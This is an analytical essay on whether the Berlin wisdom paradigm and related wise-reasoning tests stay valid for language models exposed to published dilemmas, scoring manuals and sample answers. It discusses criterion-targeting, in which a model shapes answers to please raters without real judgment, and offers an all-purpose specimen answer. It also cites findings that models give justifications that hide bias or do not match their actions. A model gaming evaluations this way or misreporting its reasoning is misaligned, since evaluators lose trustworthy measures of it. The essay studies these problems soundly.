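# Do wisdom tests stay valid when a language model knows how they are scored?

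## How wisdom tests are scored and which parts are public

Wisdom tests are psychological measures of how well people think about hard questions in life, such as whether to give up a career for a family, or what to do when a friend threatens suicide. Some are questionnaires in which people rate themselves. In others, people talk freely about a dilemma and trained raters score the answer against written criteria. The best-known test with open answers is the Berlin wisdom paradigm, which Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin developed from the 1980s onward. They treat wisdom as expert knowledge about the conduct and meaning of life, and they have published most of what someone would need to run the test.

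In one of their dilemmas, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and participants say what one, or she, should consider and do. *Wisdom*, Baltes and Staudinger's 2000 review of the project, prints two shortened answers. The low scorer says that marriage at that age "would be utterly wrong" and that someone has to tell the girl so. The high scorer agrees that such a marriage is on average "not a good thing", but considers cases where the average might not apply, such as if the girl has a terminal illness, has just lost her parents, or lives in another culture or historical period. The high scorer adds that one should also think about how to talk with her and about her emotional state.

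Anyone who reads those two answers learns something about how to do well on the next dilemma. This hardly matters with human participants, because they normally take the test without preparation. In *How to measure wisdom*, a comparison of four wisdom measures, Glück, König and colleagues (2013) note that participants in Berlin studies know neither the rating criteria nor that the researchers are testing them for wisdom. But a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from vast quantities of text, which may include the freely available PDF that contains both answers. A high score from the model could therefore reflect good judgment about life, knowledge of what raters reward, or memory of the item.

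*Item exposure* means that the test-taker has already seen the dilemma or answers to it, and *criteria exposure* means having already seen the rules raters use to score answers. How much material a test-taker could have seen depends on how the test works.

### From the warm-up to the score

*Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994) describes the procedure in enough detail for another laboratory to copy it. A session begins with practice in thinking aloud, which means voicing every thought while working on a problem. Participants multiply 24 by 36, name 20 animals, and recount each left and right turn on their way to the laboratory. Naming animals is useful practice because people tend to go quiet while they search for the next one, and the researchers want to hear that search. The interviewer follows a fixed script and prompts anyone who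 stays silent for ten seconds. Participants then practice on problems with no correct solution, such as planning a special dinner for eight.

Each participant gets a card with a dilemma typed on it. In one dilemma, Joyce, a 60-year-old widow, has recently completed a business degree and opened her own firm when she hears that her son is on his own with two small children. She can give up the business and live with him, or help pay for child care. The participant reads the card aloud and talks until they have nothing left to say. Participants may ask for more information about Joyce, but the interviewer cannot supply any.

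These instructions reveal a little of the scoring key even to ordinary participants. The interviewer explains beforehand that life planning involves weighing options and their consequences, and invites participants to name any further information they need. Raters later give credit for doing both, though nobody tells participants this.

Staff transcribe the recording word for word, and raters work from the transcript. The Berlin team recruited raters through newspaper advertisements for people who often gave advice and had experience evaluating texts. In training, raters first score seven vehicles, from a bicycle to a semi-trailer, on how well each would haul heavy cargo over a long distance. They then rate four fairy tales, first on quality and then on fantastic elements. These exercises are meant to teach them to use the whole scale and to compare each text with an ideal rather than with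 the previous one.

After that, each pair of raters receives one criterion at random. The trainers tell them nothing about the other four until all the scoring is over. The pair discusses what an ideal answer to the dilemma would contain and scores three practice answers. Training ends when their ratings match those of the project team and they can explain why. Covering all the criteria takes six to seven days.

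Each rater rates the transcript from 1 (very little resemblance to an ideal answer) to 7 (a great deal). Two raters judge each of five criteria, so every transcript receives ten ratings. Glück explains in *Wisdom*, an open textbook chapter, that the participant's score is the average of the ten. Researchers use the term *wisdom-related performance* for a score at any level and reserve the word "wise" for the very top.

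Staudinger and colleagues instruct trainers to make sure that raters do not judge the decision a participant recommends, such as whether Joyce should keep her business or close it. Raters look at the themes, reasons and options in the answer. This is sensible for a problem with no right solution, but it means that participants get credit for features of the text, and anyone with the manual can look up which features those are.

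### The five criteria

Two of the criteria, factual and procedural knowledge, apply to any kind of expertise. Baltes and Staudinger regard the other three as specific to wisdom. They print the answers about the 15-year-old without breaking down the ratings, so the match in this table is an interpretation, made by comparing phrases from the answers with the manual's definitions.

| Criterion | What raters look for | High-scoring answer | Low-scoring answer |
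|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge about life | Broad and deep knowledge of human nature, relationships and life events | Illness or bereavement as possible background; "her emotional state" | Nothing beyond the girl's age |
| Procedural knowledge about life | Strategies for making decisions, weighing goals and giving advice | "adequate ways of talking with the girl" | One instruction: tell her it is not possible |
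| Lifespan contextualism | The problem seen in the context of age, culture, history and personal biography | "special life circumstances"; "another culture or historical period" | Age 15 settles the matter |
| Value relativism | Distance from one's own values and attention to those of the people concerned | "a value system different from ours" | "utterly wrong"; "irresponsible" |
| Recognition and management of uncertainty | Acceptance that information is incomplete and the future open, with ways to act anyway | "Perhaps"; "the average case does not fit" | "No, no way" |

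The fit is loose in places. The remark about another culture could earn credit for contextualism and for value relativism alike. Value relativism also has a limit built into it: Staudinger and colleagues want the ideal answer to recognise that some basic principles are not up for exchange, and Baltes and Staudinger add that wisdom includes a concern for virtue and the common good. (Whether five such criteria capture wisdom at all is a matter of dispute among psychologists.)

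The high-scoring answer, as printed, would probably not earn top marks. It recognises uncertainty but offers almost nothing on managing it, and it lists possible circumstances without working through any of them. Baltes and Staudinger shortened the answer, so the full transcript may well have covered both. But someone who copied only the excerpt's style, the "perhaps" and the string of exceptions, would miss part of what raters want.

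In the manual, Staudinger and colleagues describe an ideal answer for every criterion and give rules, close to a checklist, for what deserves a 1, a 4 and a 7. On factual knowledge, an answer that stays with the themes on the card gets a 1. An answer that adds themes but treats them superficially gets a 4, and a 7 requires broad coverage and at least two relevant themes discussed in depth. A 7 on procedural knowledge normally requires at least two scenarios worked out in detail. On uncertainty, a participant can get a 1 for treating the future as fully predictable, for instance by requesting no additional information.

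The manual also contains the three practice answers about Joyce. In the low one, the speaker wants no further information, has already decided, and remarks that trying to consider everything "eventually drives you crazy". The high one opens by asking whether the son is an only child and whether he even wants his mother to bring up the children. The speaker then considers Joyce's health and her obligations to her employees, and suggests a trial of one or two weeks and a temporary housekeeper. In a part that does not seem very wise, the speaker also speculates without evidence that Joyce herself may have caused her son's separation.

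The project team wrote these three answers, rather than taking them from participants, to represent low, middle and high ratings on all five criteria. The answers show that people who know the criteria can write a high-scoring answer, but this was not an experiment, because the same team designed the test and set the official ratings.

### How consistent the scores are

Psychologists express agreement between raters as a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Glück and colleagues calculated it for each criterion in an Austrian study that compared 47 people whom others had nominated as wise with 47 people of similar age and gender. Agreement was .72 for procedural knowledge, .68 for factual knowledge, .61 for value relativism, .53 for uncertainty and .47 for lifespan contextualism. Agreement was higher in earlier studies. Glück and colleagues suspect that their student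 raters, though carefully trained, were less suited to the job than middle-aged academics.

The total score is more reliable than the scores for its parts. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent a set of ratings is, was .85 across the ten ratings. Baltes and Staudinger report that when the same adults retook the test after a year, their two sets of scores correlated between .65 and .94. It is therefore reasonable to compare a model and a person on total score, but a small difference on contextualism alone would mean little.

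Scores on the five criteria are also correlated, at .50 to .77 in Baltes and Staudinger and slightly lower, at .39 to .76, in the Austrian data. Each pair of raters knows only its own criterion, so this cannot come from one rater who liked an answer and scored it high on all five. The correlations alone are not enough to tell whether the criteria share a real common quality or all ten raters are responding to the same fluent answer, rich in content.

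Baltes and Staudinger count an answer as wise only if it rates high on all five criteria, for example above 5 on each, so a high average is not enough. Typical scores are much lower. Clinical psychologists, whose work deals with life problems, averaged 3.8 over two studies. In Austria the wisdom nominees averaged 3.17 and the comparison group 2.62. Scores rose in an experiment where people could first discuss the dilemma with someone close to them and then reflect, but in the standard session they answer alone and unprepared. A model that scored above 5 on every criterion would be well above all these group averages, and it would be reasonable to ask how it reached those scores.

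Baltes and Staudinger faced a similar suspicion about people, that psychologists might do well on the test simply because other psychologists had designed it. To check, the Berlin group compared clinical psychologists with 21 public figures, none of them psychologists. A panel of non-psychologists had nominated the 21 as wise without using the Berlin definition. The nominees did at least as well as the clinical psychologists, so people can score well without professional familiarity with the theory. The comparison doesn't show whether familiarity helps those who have it.

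### The wise-reasoning tests

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, and his colleagues developed a related method. They score how people reason about social conflicts and leave factual knowledge out of it. Grossmann (2017), in *Wisdom in Context*, names four features:

- intellectual humility, or recognising the limits of one's own knowledge
- taking perspectives broader than the issue at hand
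- sensitivity to the possibility that social relations will change
- compromise between different opinions, or integration of them

According to Glück, an earlier version from 2010 had six criteria, including flexible predictions and searching for a way to resolve the conflict.

Participants read invented newspaper articles about conflicts between groups, or real letters to the American advice column "Dear Abby". In one letter, a woman complains that her sister-in-law, Dawn, chose and ordered a headstone for Dawn's late parents without waiting for her two brothers and now expects them to pay their share. The interviewer asks what will happen next, why, and what should be done. Researchers then code the answer for the features.

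This method overlaps considerably with Berlin's. Both reward people for admitting uncertainty and for looking at a problem from more than one side, so a test-taker who had learned the criteria of one would have a head start on the other. Brienza, Kung and colleagues, in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance* (2018), measured the same qualities differently, using the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, in which people report on their own thinking in a concrete situation.

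### What a model could have read

In 1994 a reader had to order the Berlin manual from the institute for ten German marks. Today anyone can download it from the Max Planck Society's online repository. For the wise-reasoning tests, the University of Waterloo's *Wisdom Measures* page lists the coding manual from the 2010 study and the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale in three languages.

| Material | What is openly available |
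|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Fourteen problem texts, including Joyce (Staudinger and colleagues); the 15-year-old girl and a friend's suicide call (Baltes and Staudinger); the headstone letter (Grossmann) |
| Criteria | The five Berlin criteria (all the Berlin sources above); the wise-reasoning features (Grossmann) |
| Rater manuals | The Berlin training script, with rules for scores of 1, 4 and 7 (Staudinger and colleagues); the wise-reasoning coding manual (listed by the University of Waterloo) |
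| Specimen answers | Two about the 15-year-old (Baltes and Staudinger); three about Joyce (Staudinger and colleagues); one idealised quotation per criterion, on people who have not achieved what they planned (Glück and colleagues); sample responses to the headstone letter (Grossmann) |

All four kinds of material are public, though not always in the same place. The manual does not include the item about the 15-year-old who wants to marry, so a model could have been exposed to that item without the detailed scoring rules, or to the rules without the item. Variants of the item are also public, such as the one in Glück's chapter, where the girl wants to move out of the family home. Glück illustrates value relativism there by asking whether the participant considers that the girl's family may have a different cultural background, which comes close to printing the answer beside the question. The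 "Dear Abby" letters came from a newspaper column, so they were public before any psychologist used them.

These publications don't include a large collection of complete, genuine answers with their ratings. The answers about the 15-year-old are abridged, the project team made up the ones about Joyce, and the quotations in Glück and colleagues are idealised. A model could learn the criteria thoroughly from this material, but it would find few full-length answers to memorise.

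None of this proves that a particular model was trained on any of the test materials. Developers seldom publish a full list of their training text, and a given PDF may not have been included. The criteria are the part most likely to be in the training text, because so many articles and textbooks repeat them. The detailed rules for giving a 4 or a 7 are less likely to be there.

A model could acquire the relevant habits at two stages. In *pre-training*, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of documents, and picks up facts, styles and sometimes whole passages. This is the most obvious source of item exposure and criteria exposure. In *post-training*, which comes afterwards, the model produces answers and the developer reinforces those that human raters or scoring rules prefer. If the raters prefer answers that weigh several perspectives and admit uncertainty,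 the model will learn to give such answers to dilemmas in general. It could then do well on the Berlin criteria without having read them.

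## When knowing the criteria makes a score misleading

A model that has learned the five criteria from published articles or post-training can try to meet them. Whether this makes its score misleading depends on what the criteria are, and there are two ways to interpret them.

The criteria may be a definition of what the test measures. A lifeguard course might require candidates to swim 200 metres. Someone who knows this beforehand, trains for it and swims the distance hasn't cheated, because that is exactly what the course requires. Likewise, if wisdom-related knowledge is just knowledge with the five qualities, a test-taker who aims for those qualities and achieves them has shown that knowledge.

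Or the criteria may be signs of something raters cannot see. A landlord notices that careful tenants tend to have clean cars and starts checking applicants' cars. This works until word gets around and careless applicants wash their cars too. The landlord then learns nothing by looking, although the original observation was correct. If admitting uncertainty is a sign of good judgment in the same way, a test-taker who knows the criteria can admit uncertainty without having good judgment.

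Knowing the criteria can therefore damage *construct validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the quality that the test's designers want to measure, but mainly if the criteria are signs of wisdom. If they define wisdom, the remaining risk is that raters give credit for the mere mention of a theme. A model can know that raters look for rich factual knowledge about life without having any, and such raters would still give it a high score.

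### Ardelt's objection and the Berlin reply

Baltes and Staudinger write that the five criteria define the quality of the expert knowledge they call wisdom. Banicki (2009), in *The Berlin Wisdom Paradigm*, a conceptual analysis of the project, also takes the criteria as the group's definition of wisdom. Baltes and Staudinger think the criteria suit state constitutions, religious writings and autobiographies as well as spoken answers, and they regard individuals as only one kind of carrier of wisdom. On this view, raters can score a language model's answer like any other text, without settling how the model produced it.

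Other parts of the same article fit better with the idea that the criteria are signs of wisdom. Baltes and Staudinger write that wisdom is more than any empirical method can capture. Their general account of it includes a union of mind and character, and none of the five criteria covers character directly. They were considering a further criterion, on whether people use their knowledge for the good of themselves and others. Until then they had treated that motive as a correlate of practically all the existing criteria, and so expected it to accompany high scores. That expectation may be reasonable for people who have never seen the criteria, but it is much less safe for a test-taker who produces high-scoring answers on purpose.

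Monika Ardelt, a sociologist at the University of Florida, argued in *Wisdom as Expert Knowledge System* (2004) that the Berlin tests measure intellectual knowledge and miss what makes a person wise. As Glück explains in her textbook chapter, Ardelt regards wisdom as a personality characteristic with three dimensions, one of which is compassion. Someone could explain very well how to cope with a bereavement and still cope badly with their own.

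This objection applies even if the scoring criteria never leak. If Ardelt is right, even an unprepared person's score measures only knowledge, so nobody could infer from a language model's score that the model is wise.

Baltes and Kunzmann (2004) replied for the Berlin group in *The Two Faces of Wisdom*. They argued that researchers can legitimately study wisdom in several ways, including as a body of expert knowledge and judgment or through wise people and what they produce. In their view, wise people only ever approximate wisdom. They also rejected the charge that their theory was about "cold" cognition, because it includes emotional, motivational and social factors among the causes, correlates and consequences of wisdom.

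Some evidence supports the last point. In one Berlin study, which Baltes and Staudinger summarise, participants took 14 tests that yielded 33 measures of intelligence, thinking style, creativity and personality. Ten of the measures helped predict wisdom-related performance and together accounted for 40% of its variance. Intelligence on its own contributed only 2%, so the wisdom test is not just an intelligence test. But Baltes and Staudinger concede that, apart from such correlations and the study of wisdom nominees, they had no evidence linking high scores to how people behave.

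The reply seems strong when applied to people. Baltes and Staudinger think this expertise comes from long practice, mentors and mastering critical experiences, and a life like that probably shapes character too. A language model learns from text and feedback, so it may acquire the knowledge without the compassion or motives that usually accompany it in people. Correlations from human studies are therefore weak grounds for assuming that a model has either.

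The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* (Glück, 2020) cites the Berlin reply as saying that the group's model describes wisdom-related knowledge, not wisdom itself. If so, the criteria can define wisdom-related knowledge and still be only signs of wisdom. The same high score could then be valid as a measure of that knowledge but misleading as a measure of wisdom.

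Glück offers herself as an example. After more than twenty years of research, she can respond to a difficult life problem in a way that raters would probably score as wise. Yet in family conflicts and useless meetings, she yells, slams doors and curses, or at least would like to. She knows the scoring criteria about as well as anyone can, but she also thinks she has become quite skilled at considering different perspectives and knowing the limits of her knowledge. Her answers could come from that skill, from knowing what raters want, or from both.

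Glück suggests asking three questions about any quality to separate the components of wisdom from things that merely accompany it. Can a person be wise without it? Can a person have it and not be wise? Would increasing it also increase wisdom? Gratitude, for instance, is more common among wise people, but plenty of grateful people are not particularly wise, and making people more grateful is unlikely to make them wiser. Knowledge of the Berlin criteria gives a similar result on the first two questions. The public figures nominated as wise did well without any training in the theory, and people can memorise the five criteria without being wise. The third question is harder to answer, because someone who learns from a scoring manual to ask whose values are at stake before giving advice has still learned something useful.

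Researchers who test language models on ethics face much the same problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Haas and colleagues (2026), who set out this distinction, also described the *facsimile problem*. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, explains it as the difficulty of finding out whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The overview notes that we often explain people's performance by their competence, but that this explanation is in dispute for models.

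### How much damage criteria knowledge can do

Test theory ordinarily treats a score as a true value plus error. If the criteria are signs, the formula needs a further term for knowledge of them:

S = W + bK + e

S is the score, W is wisdom, K is knowledge of the criteria, b is the number of points each unit of K adds, and e is random error, for instance from inconsistent raters. We assume that W, K and e are independent, so people who know the criteria are on average as wise as others. We set the variance of W to 1 and the variance of e to 0.25, which are round figures for illustration, not estimates.

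Wisdom is the only thing that S and W share, so their covariance is 1. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

corr(S, W) = 1 / √(1 + var(bK) + 0.25)

| Who knows the criteria | Variance of bK | Correlation of score with wisdom | Effect on the mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1/√1.25 = .89 | None |
| Everyone, equally | 0 | 1/√1.25 = .89 | Rises by bK |
| Some more than others | 1 | 1/√2.25 = .67 | Rises by the average of bK |

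Scores become a worse measure of wisdom when some test-takers know the criteria better than others. If all of them know the criteria equally well, every score rises by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. In the last row, wisdom accounts for 44% of the variance in scores, down from 80%, and knowledge of the criteria accounts for another 44%.

The usual checks on a test's consistency would not reveal the problem. Suppose everyone takes the test twice and only the random error changes. The two sets of scores correlate at .80 when nobody knows the criteria and at .89 when some test-takers know them better than others. Those who know the criteria still know them the second time, so the test looks more reliable even though it measures wisdom less well.

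If several models have read the same articles and make equal use of them, their ranking is as trustworthy as it would have been without the articles. Post-training makes equal use doubtful, because developers reward different kinds of answer. Errors aside, a model with a wisdom of 0.5 that gains a full point from knowing the criteria will score 1.5 and look wiser than a model with a wisdom of 1 that gains nothing. If wisdom, criteria knowledge and error are all normally distributed, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen test-takers is the wiser 85% of the time when the correlation between score and wisdom is .89, and 73% of the time when it is .67. The same doubt applies to two versions of one model, since a rise in score after further post-training could come from wisdom (W) or from the effect of knowing the criteria (bK).

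Knowing the criteria distorts comparisons with people more than comparisons between models, even if every model knows the criteria equally well. Participants in Berlin studies do not know them, so the whole of bK adds to the models' advantage. If a model were exactly as wise as the average person and knowing the criteria added one point to its score, which is one standard deviation of human wisdom on this scale, it would score higher than about 81% of people, leaving aside error in the model's own score. Researchers could give people the criteria too, but the comparison would be fair only if people used them as effectively as the model did.

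The formula leaves out at least two things. First, wisdom and knowledge of the criteria may be correlated, because wise test-takers may pick up the criteria more easily and learning the criteria may make people a little wiser. If W and bK correlate at .5, the correlation between score and wisdom falls only to .83 instead of .67. Second, the Berlin scale stops at 7. If all models know the criteria so well that their scores crowd together near the top, the scores will hide real differences between the models even if they all know the criteria equally well.

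This also assumes that the criteria are signs of wisdom. If they define it instead, and the extra points come from real substance in the answers, then bK is part of the quality that the test should measure. With a variance of 1 for bK, the score's correlation with that broader quality is .94, compared with .89 without bK. The same data could therefore mean that the test has got worse or better, and no statistic computed from the scores can show which.

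### An answer for almost any dilemma

It is easier to judge what criteria knowledge can achieve with an example. The following answer touches on all five criteria, and its author needed no particular dilemma in mind to write it:

> There is no simple answer, and I would want to know more before saying anything definite. A lot depends on how old the people are, what they have been through and what their family and culture expect of them. What seems right to me may not seem right to them, although nobody should come to serious harm. People under strain often see fewer options than they have, and relationships can change after a decision like this. I would talk with everyone concerned, go through the short-term and long-term consequences of each option, and start with a step they can reverse. I would have a second plan ready in case that didn't work, and look at the situation again in a few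 months.

The answer would work for both Joyce, the widow who has to choose between her new firm and her grandchildren, and the 15-year-old who wants to marry. It probably wouldn't get top marks for either, because it doesn't discuss anything in depth or work through a scenario. But the Berlin manual allows a 4 on factual knowledge for themes treated superficially. If raters were equally generous on the other criteria, the answer would average 4, slightly above the clinical psychologists and well above the Austrian wisdom nominees. Careful raters might give it less, but a test-taker would only need to partly fool the raters to score higher than most people.

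Nothing in the answer depends on the details of the case, such as the fact that Joyce has employees or that her son may not want her to move in. The same answer could be given, word for word, to a different dilemma. It also doesn't show which considerations matter most. It mentions culture, age, family expectations and future relationships, whether or not they affect the decision. In her textbook chapter, Glück describes a wise person as someone who listens carefully to the advice-seeker's account before suggesting more than one possible approach. The suggestions in the all-purpose answer are chosen without reference to any such account.

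It fails worst on another Berlin dilemma, in which a friend telephones and says that he or she has decided to commit suicide. The right response is to keep the friend talking, find out whether the danger is immediate and get help at once. Going through long-term consequences and suggesting another look at the situation in a few months would be terrible advice. Phrases like these are signs of wisdom in Joyce's case, but here they would show that the speaker has not understood the problem.

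Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, distinguish strategies for handling a problem, such as intellectual humility, from the ability to choose the right strategy for the situation, which they treat as a form of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). A model that gives the all-purpose answer uses every strategy at once, so it never has to choose. Johnson and colleagues suggest that developers might first train models to identify when humility is appropriate, and then to be humble in the right way. They also warn that an answer "may please a human judge for the wrong reasons".

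Short dilemmas make this hard to notice. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that language models generally did better than non-expert humans on the ethical vignettes that researchers normally use. They argue that such tests may substantially overestimate models' abilities because the vignettes already pick out the morally relevant features. A Berlin dilemma instead requires the test-taker to supply most of the considerations. But it also has little irrelevant detail, so it is a better test of thinking up considerations than of identifying the important ones.

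Real models have given something like the all-purpose answer to moral dilemmas. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorts the explanations of 13 models by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The models overwhelmingly used the language of the two highest stages, where people appeal to general principles, with "near-robotic" consistency across dilemmas. The researchers call this *moral ventriloquism* and suspect that post-training causes it, though they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Consistency alone is not strong evidence of a problem, since a person of firm principles would also argue in a similar way about different cases. It is more worrying that, in some of the models, the stated justification did not match the chosen action.

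Automatic scoring could make this problem worse. *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025) describes a system that breaks written answers to dilemmas into words, looks for linguistic markers of five components of wisdom, and applies 21 rules from the literature to calculate a wisdom score. Because such a system reduces the criteria to surface signs, a test-taker who knew the markers could supply them with very little effort.

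A capable model would give a fuller answer than the specimen above. It could mention Joyce by name, discuss her employees and propose a two-week trial while following the same template. Such details therefore do not prove that the model has reasoned about the case. A better check is to change the facts of the case. If the card added that Joyce's son had already found good child care and had asked her not to come, most of the dilemma would be gone, and a model that still weighed the two options would be following its template.

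### Three explanations and their predictions

Evaluators could also read the model's own account of its reasoning, but such accounts are unreliable. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which models justified answers that researchers had biased, without mentioning the bias. It also cites Haas and colleagues, who recommend evaluations that actively try to show that a model is *not* reasoning. For wisdom tests, that means looking for conditions in which different explanations of a high score predict different results.

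A model can score well on a wisdom test in three ways. In *item recall*, it remembers the dilemma or answers to it. In *criterion-targeting*, it shapes its answer to show the features that raters reward, whether or not they help with the dilemma. With real competence, it works out what matters in the case. A model may do all three, and a competent one may well add a few phrases to please raters, so a score probably reflects a mix of these in varying degrees.

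New dilemmas can expose item recall, but they do little to show whether a model is competent or just targeting the criteria, because the same all-purpose answer suits new and old dilemmas alike. *Undisclosed criteria*, scoring rules that are neither published nor told to the test-taker, should work better. Even they may fail if they overlap with the published criteria or if the model guesses them, as candidates in other tests sometimes do. The most informative cases are probably those where the usual tentative, balanced answer is wrong, but scoring them would require someone to judge the decision a participant recommends, which Berlin raters deliberately do not do.

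| Explanation of the high score | Published dilemmas | New dilemmas | Undisclosed criteria | Cases where the usual answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item recall | High scores where a good answer is in print, perhaps with its themes or phrases | Lower scores, especially where no published dilemma is similar | Low scores on new dilemmas; a remembered answer may still do well on an old one | An answer that fits the nearest published dilemma better than the case |
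| Criterion-targeting | High scores | High scores, with much the same features each time | Lower scores, unless the criteria overlap with published ones or the model guesses them | The usual balanced answer, which may score well on the five criteria and still be bad advice |
| Real competence | High scores | High scores, with content that changes with the case | High scores, if the criteria capture good judgment | A different answer, with reasons that come from the case |

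## What raised and did not raise people's scores on wisdom tasks

Psychologists have raised people's scores on the Berlin dilemmas by about one standard deviation with no more than fifteen minutes of preparation. They changed only what people did just before answering, without teaching them anything about the dilemmas or telling them the five criteria. The Berlin group calls this *activation*, which means helping people use knowledge they already have. If this explanation is right, a score can go up even though the test-taker has learned nothing new and has not tried to please the raters.

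But other instructions had little effect or lowered some participants' scores. Some of the successful ones asked people to do things that raters reward, so the gains could come partly from the experimenter steering participants toward the scoring criteria.

### Discussing the dilemma first

Staudinger and Baltes (1996) observed in *Interactive Minds* that the standard session is an odd way to deal with a serious problem. Participants must immediately say everything they think about a problem, such as a suicidal friend or a daughter who wants to leave home, to a stranger who records them. People rarely have to do this in ordinary life. In a pilot study, people said they might instead think alone for a while, ask someone whose help they value, imagine what that person would say, or consult a book.

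The experiment had 244 participants aged 20 to 70, in 122 pairs. The partners already knew each other and normally talked about life problems together. After a baseline test, the researchers randomly assigned each pair to one of five kinds of preparation. All participants then answered individually. A later article with the same main title, *Interactive Minds* (Staudinger and Joos, 2000), gives the timings and results.

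| Preparation | What people did before answering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard session | Nothing; they began to think aloud immediately | Lowest scores |
| Thinking time | Thought alone for 10 minutes | Little or no gain, and clearly below the two best groups |
| Dialogue | Discussed the dilemma with their partner for 10 minutes | No significant difference from the standard session |
| Imagined dialogue | Thought alone for 10 minutes about what people whose advice they valued might say | About one standard deviation above the standard session |
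| Dialogue and reflection | Discussed the dilemma for 10 minutes, then thought alone for 5 | About one standard deviation above the standard session |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of one standard deviation moves an average person above about 84% of those in the standard session. Total scores in a later Berlin experiment had a standard deviation of roughly 0.8 points, so the same gain might raise someone's score from 3 out of 7 to nearly 4. That is still well below the Berlin standard for a wise answer, which is a rating above 5 on every criterion.

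The comparison between thinking time and imagined dialogue is the most informative, because both groups spent ten minutes alone and differed only in their instructions. Extra time therefore cannot explain why imagined dialogue raised scores more. These participants also received no new ideas, so anything they added to their answers came from activating what they already knew.

The results for real dialogue are harder to interpret. Staudinger and Joos think people gained nothing from discussion alone because they had no chance to think it over. They point to research on children, who often improve after working with someone else rather than during it. This is plausible, but the group that reflected after talking also had fifteen minutes instead of ten, and no group spent fifteen minutes alone. A partner may also contribute ideas, so the score may partly measure the partner's knowledge.

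Older participants gained more from real dialogue than younger ones did. Baltes and Staudinger take this as a sign that conversation can bring out knowledge that people have built up over the years. If so, the same preparation will help some test-takers more than others, and scores after a discussion will partly reflect how well a person uses discussion.

None of this rules out criterion-targeting. Someone who imagines what a grandmother, a priest and a best friend would say is likely to mention several points of view, which raters credit under value relativism. The participants didn't know this, so they probably weren't trying to raise their scores, but the instruction still steered them towards something raters give credit for.

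### A journey on a cloud

The Berlin group's next training method openly targeted value relativism, one of the five criteria. Böhmig-Krumhaar (1998), in *Leistungspotentiale wert-relativierenden Denkens*, a doctoral dissertation at the Max Planck Institute, describes the method, which was a memory strategy. Böhmig-Krumhaar, Staudinger and Baltes (2002), in *Mehr Toleranz tut Not*, later published what appears to be the same experiment, since the design and number of participants match.

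The strategy adapts the method of loci, an ancient technique in which speakers remember a speech by placing its parts along an imagined route. Participants pictured themselves flying on a cloud from Berlin to Italy, Egypt and China. They first spent about five minutes at each stop describing how people there live, using a picture of a landmark and cultural objects as prompts. Then they repeated the journey with two practice dilemmas, one about career and children and one about property. At each stop they gathered thoughts on how the problem might look to people there. The interviewer could step in if someone began to give a complete answer, because participants were supposed to practise the strategy and not the test. The exercise took about an hour.

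Sixty-four adults took part, half aged 20 to 30 and half aged 60 to 70. The experimenter randomly assigned them to the training or to an untrained control group. Everyone answered two dilemmas at the start, one about a crisis of meaning and one about a 14-year-old girl who wants to leave home. At the end they answered the same two again, and then a new one about a suicidal friend. Both groups had fifteen minutes to think before each answer, and the trained participants used this time for their cloud journey.

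| Score in the final session | Trained group | Untrained group | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value relativism | 3.85 | 3.19 | 0.70 |
| Lifespan contextualism | 3.96 | 3.29 | 0.84 |
| Factual knowledge | 4.38 | 3.93 | 0.50 |
| All five criteria | 3.96 | 3.60 | 0.44 |

(The last column is calculated from the means and standard deviations in the dissertation.) The training made no significant difference to scores for procedural knowledge or uncertainty.

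On the two dilemmas that people answered twice, the training seems to have kept value relativism from falling, but did not raise it. The trained group's average went from 3.83 to 3.77, while the untrained group's fell from 3.41 to 2.95. When Böhmig-Krumhaar allowed for the trained group's higher starting level, the effect remained statistically significant, but the share of the variation in scores that it explained fell from 12% to 5%. The training also appeared to help with two criteria that it didn't target.

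The result for lifespan contextualism is easier to interpret because the two groups had started with almost equal scores. It is not very surprising, since participants had practised describing life in other countries and raters look for cultural context under this criterion. A general improvement in judgment should also have raised scores for procedural knowledge, for example through better plans for helping the girl or her parents. With 64 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of that kind.

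The untrained group got worse and reported more resistance to doing the same tasks again, but the trained group's advantage hardly changed when Böhmig-Krumhaar took this resistance into account. She notes that people usually improve when they repeat the memory and intelligence tests used in similar research. In this study, having already answered the dilemma did not help the untrained group. This is somewhat reassuring about people who take a wisdom test twice, but less so about a language model, which may have been exposed to published sample answers as well as the dilemma.

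Judging from the published averages, the trained group scored about 4.0 for value relativism on the new dilemma and the untrained group about 3.7, a difference that was not significant. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.9 points, so the training may have failed to transfer or may have worked as well as before. The new dilemma also came last and was about an emergency, in which a comparison with Egypt or China is probably less useful. Böhmig-Krumhaar acknowledges that her design cannot separate these possibilities.

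#### Longer answers

The trained participants also talked more, with answers averaging 1,112 words, compared with 781 in the control group. Length alone accounted for 41% of the variation in value-relativism scores, and once Böhmig-Krumhaar adjusted for it, the effect of training on those scores was only marginal (p = .10).

She treats the longer answers as a welcome side effect of the strategy. This is reasonable, since people need more words to express more considerations. But raters might reward quantity, or people who keep talking might eventually mention something on the scoring sheet. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Anyone who tests a language model therefore has a good reason to control for length, because a model can easily produce a thousand words on any dilemma.

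#### Was this criteria exposure?

The participants never saw the definition of value relativism or its scoring rules, but they spent an hour practising the kind of thinking that scores well under them. Böhmig-Krumhaar calls the strategy largely content-free. This is true in the sense that participants supplied every thought about Italy or China themselves, though they also learned what kind of thought to have. I would not count this as full exposure to the scoring criteria, but it is much closer to that than ten minutes with an imagined adviser.

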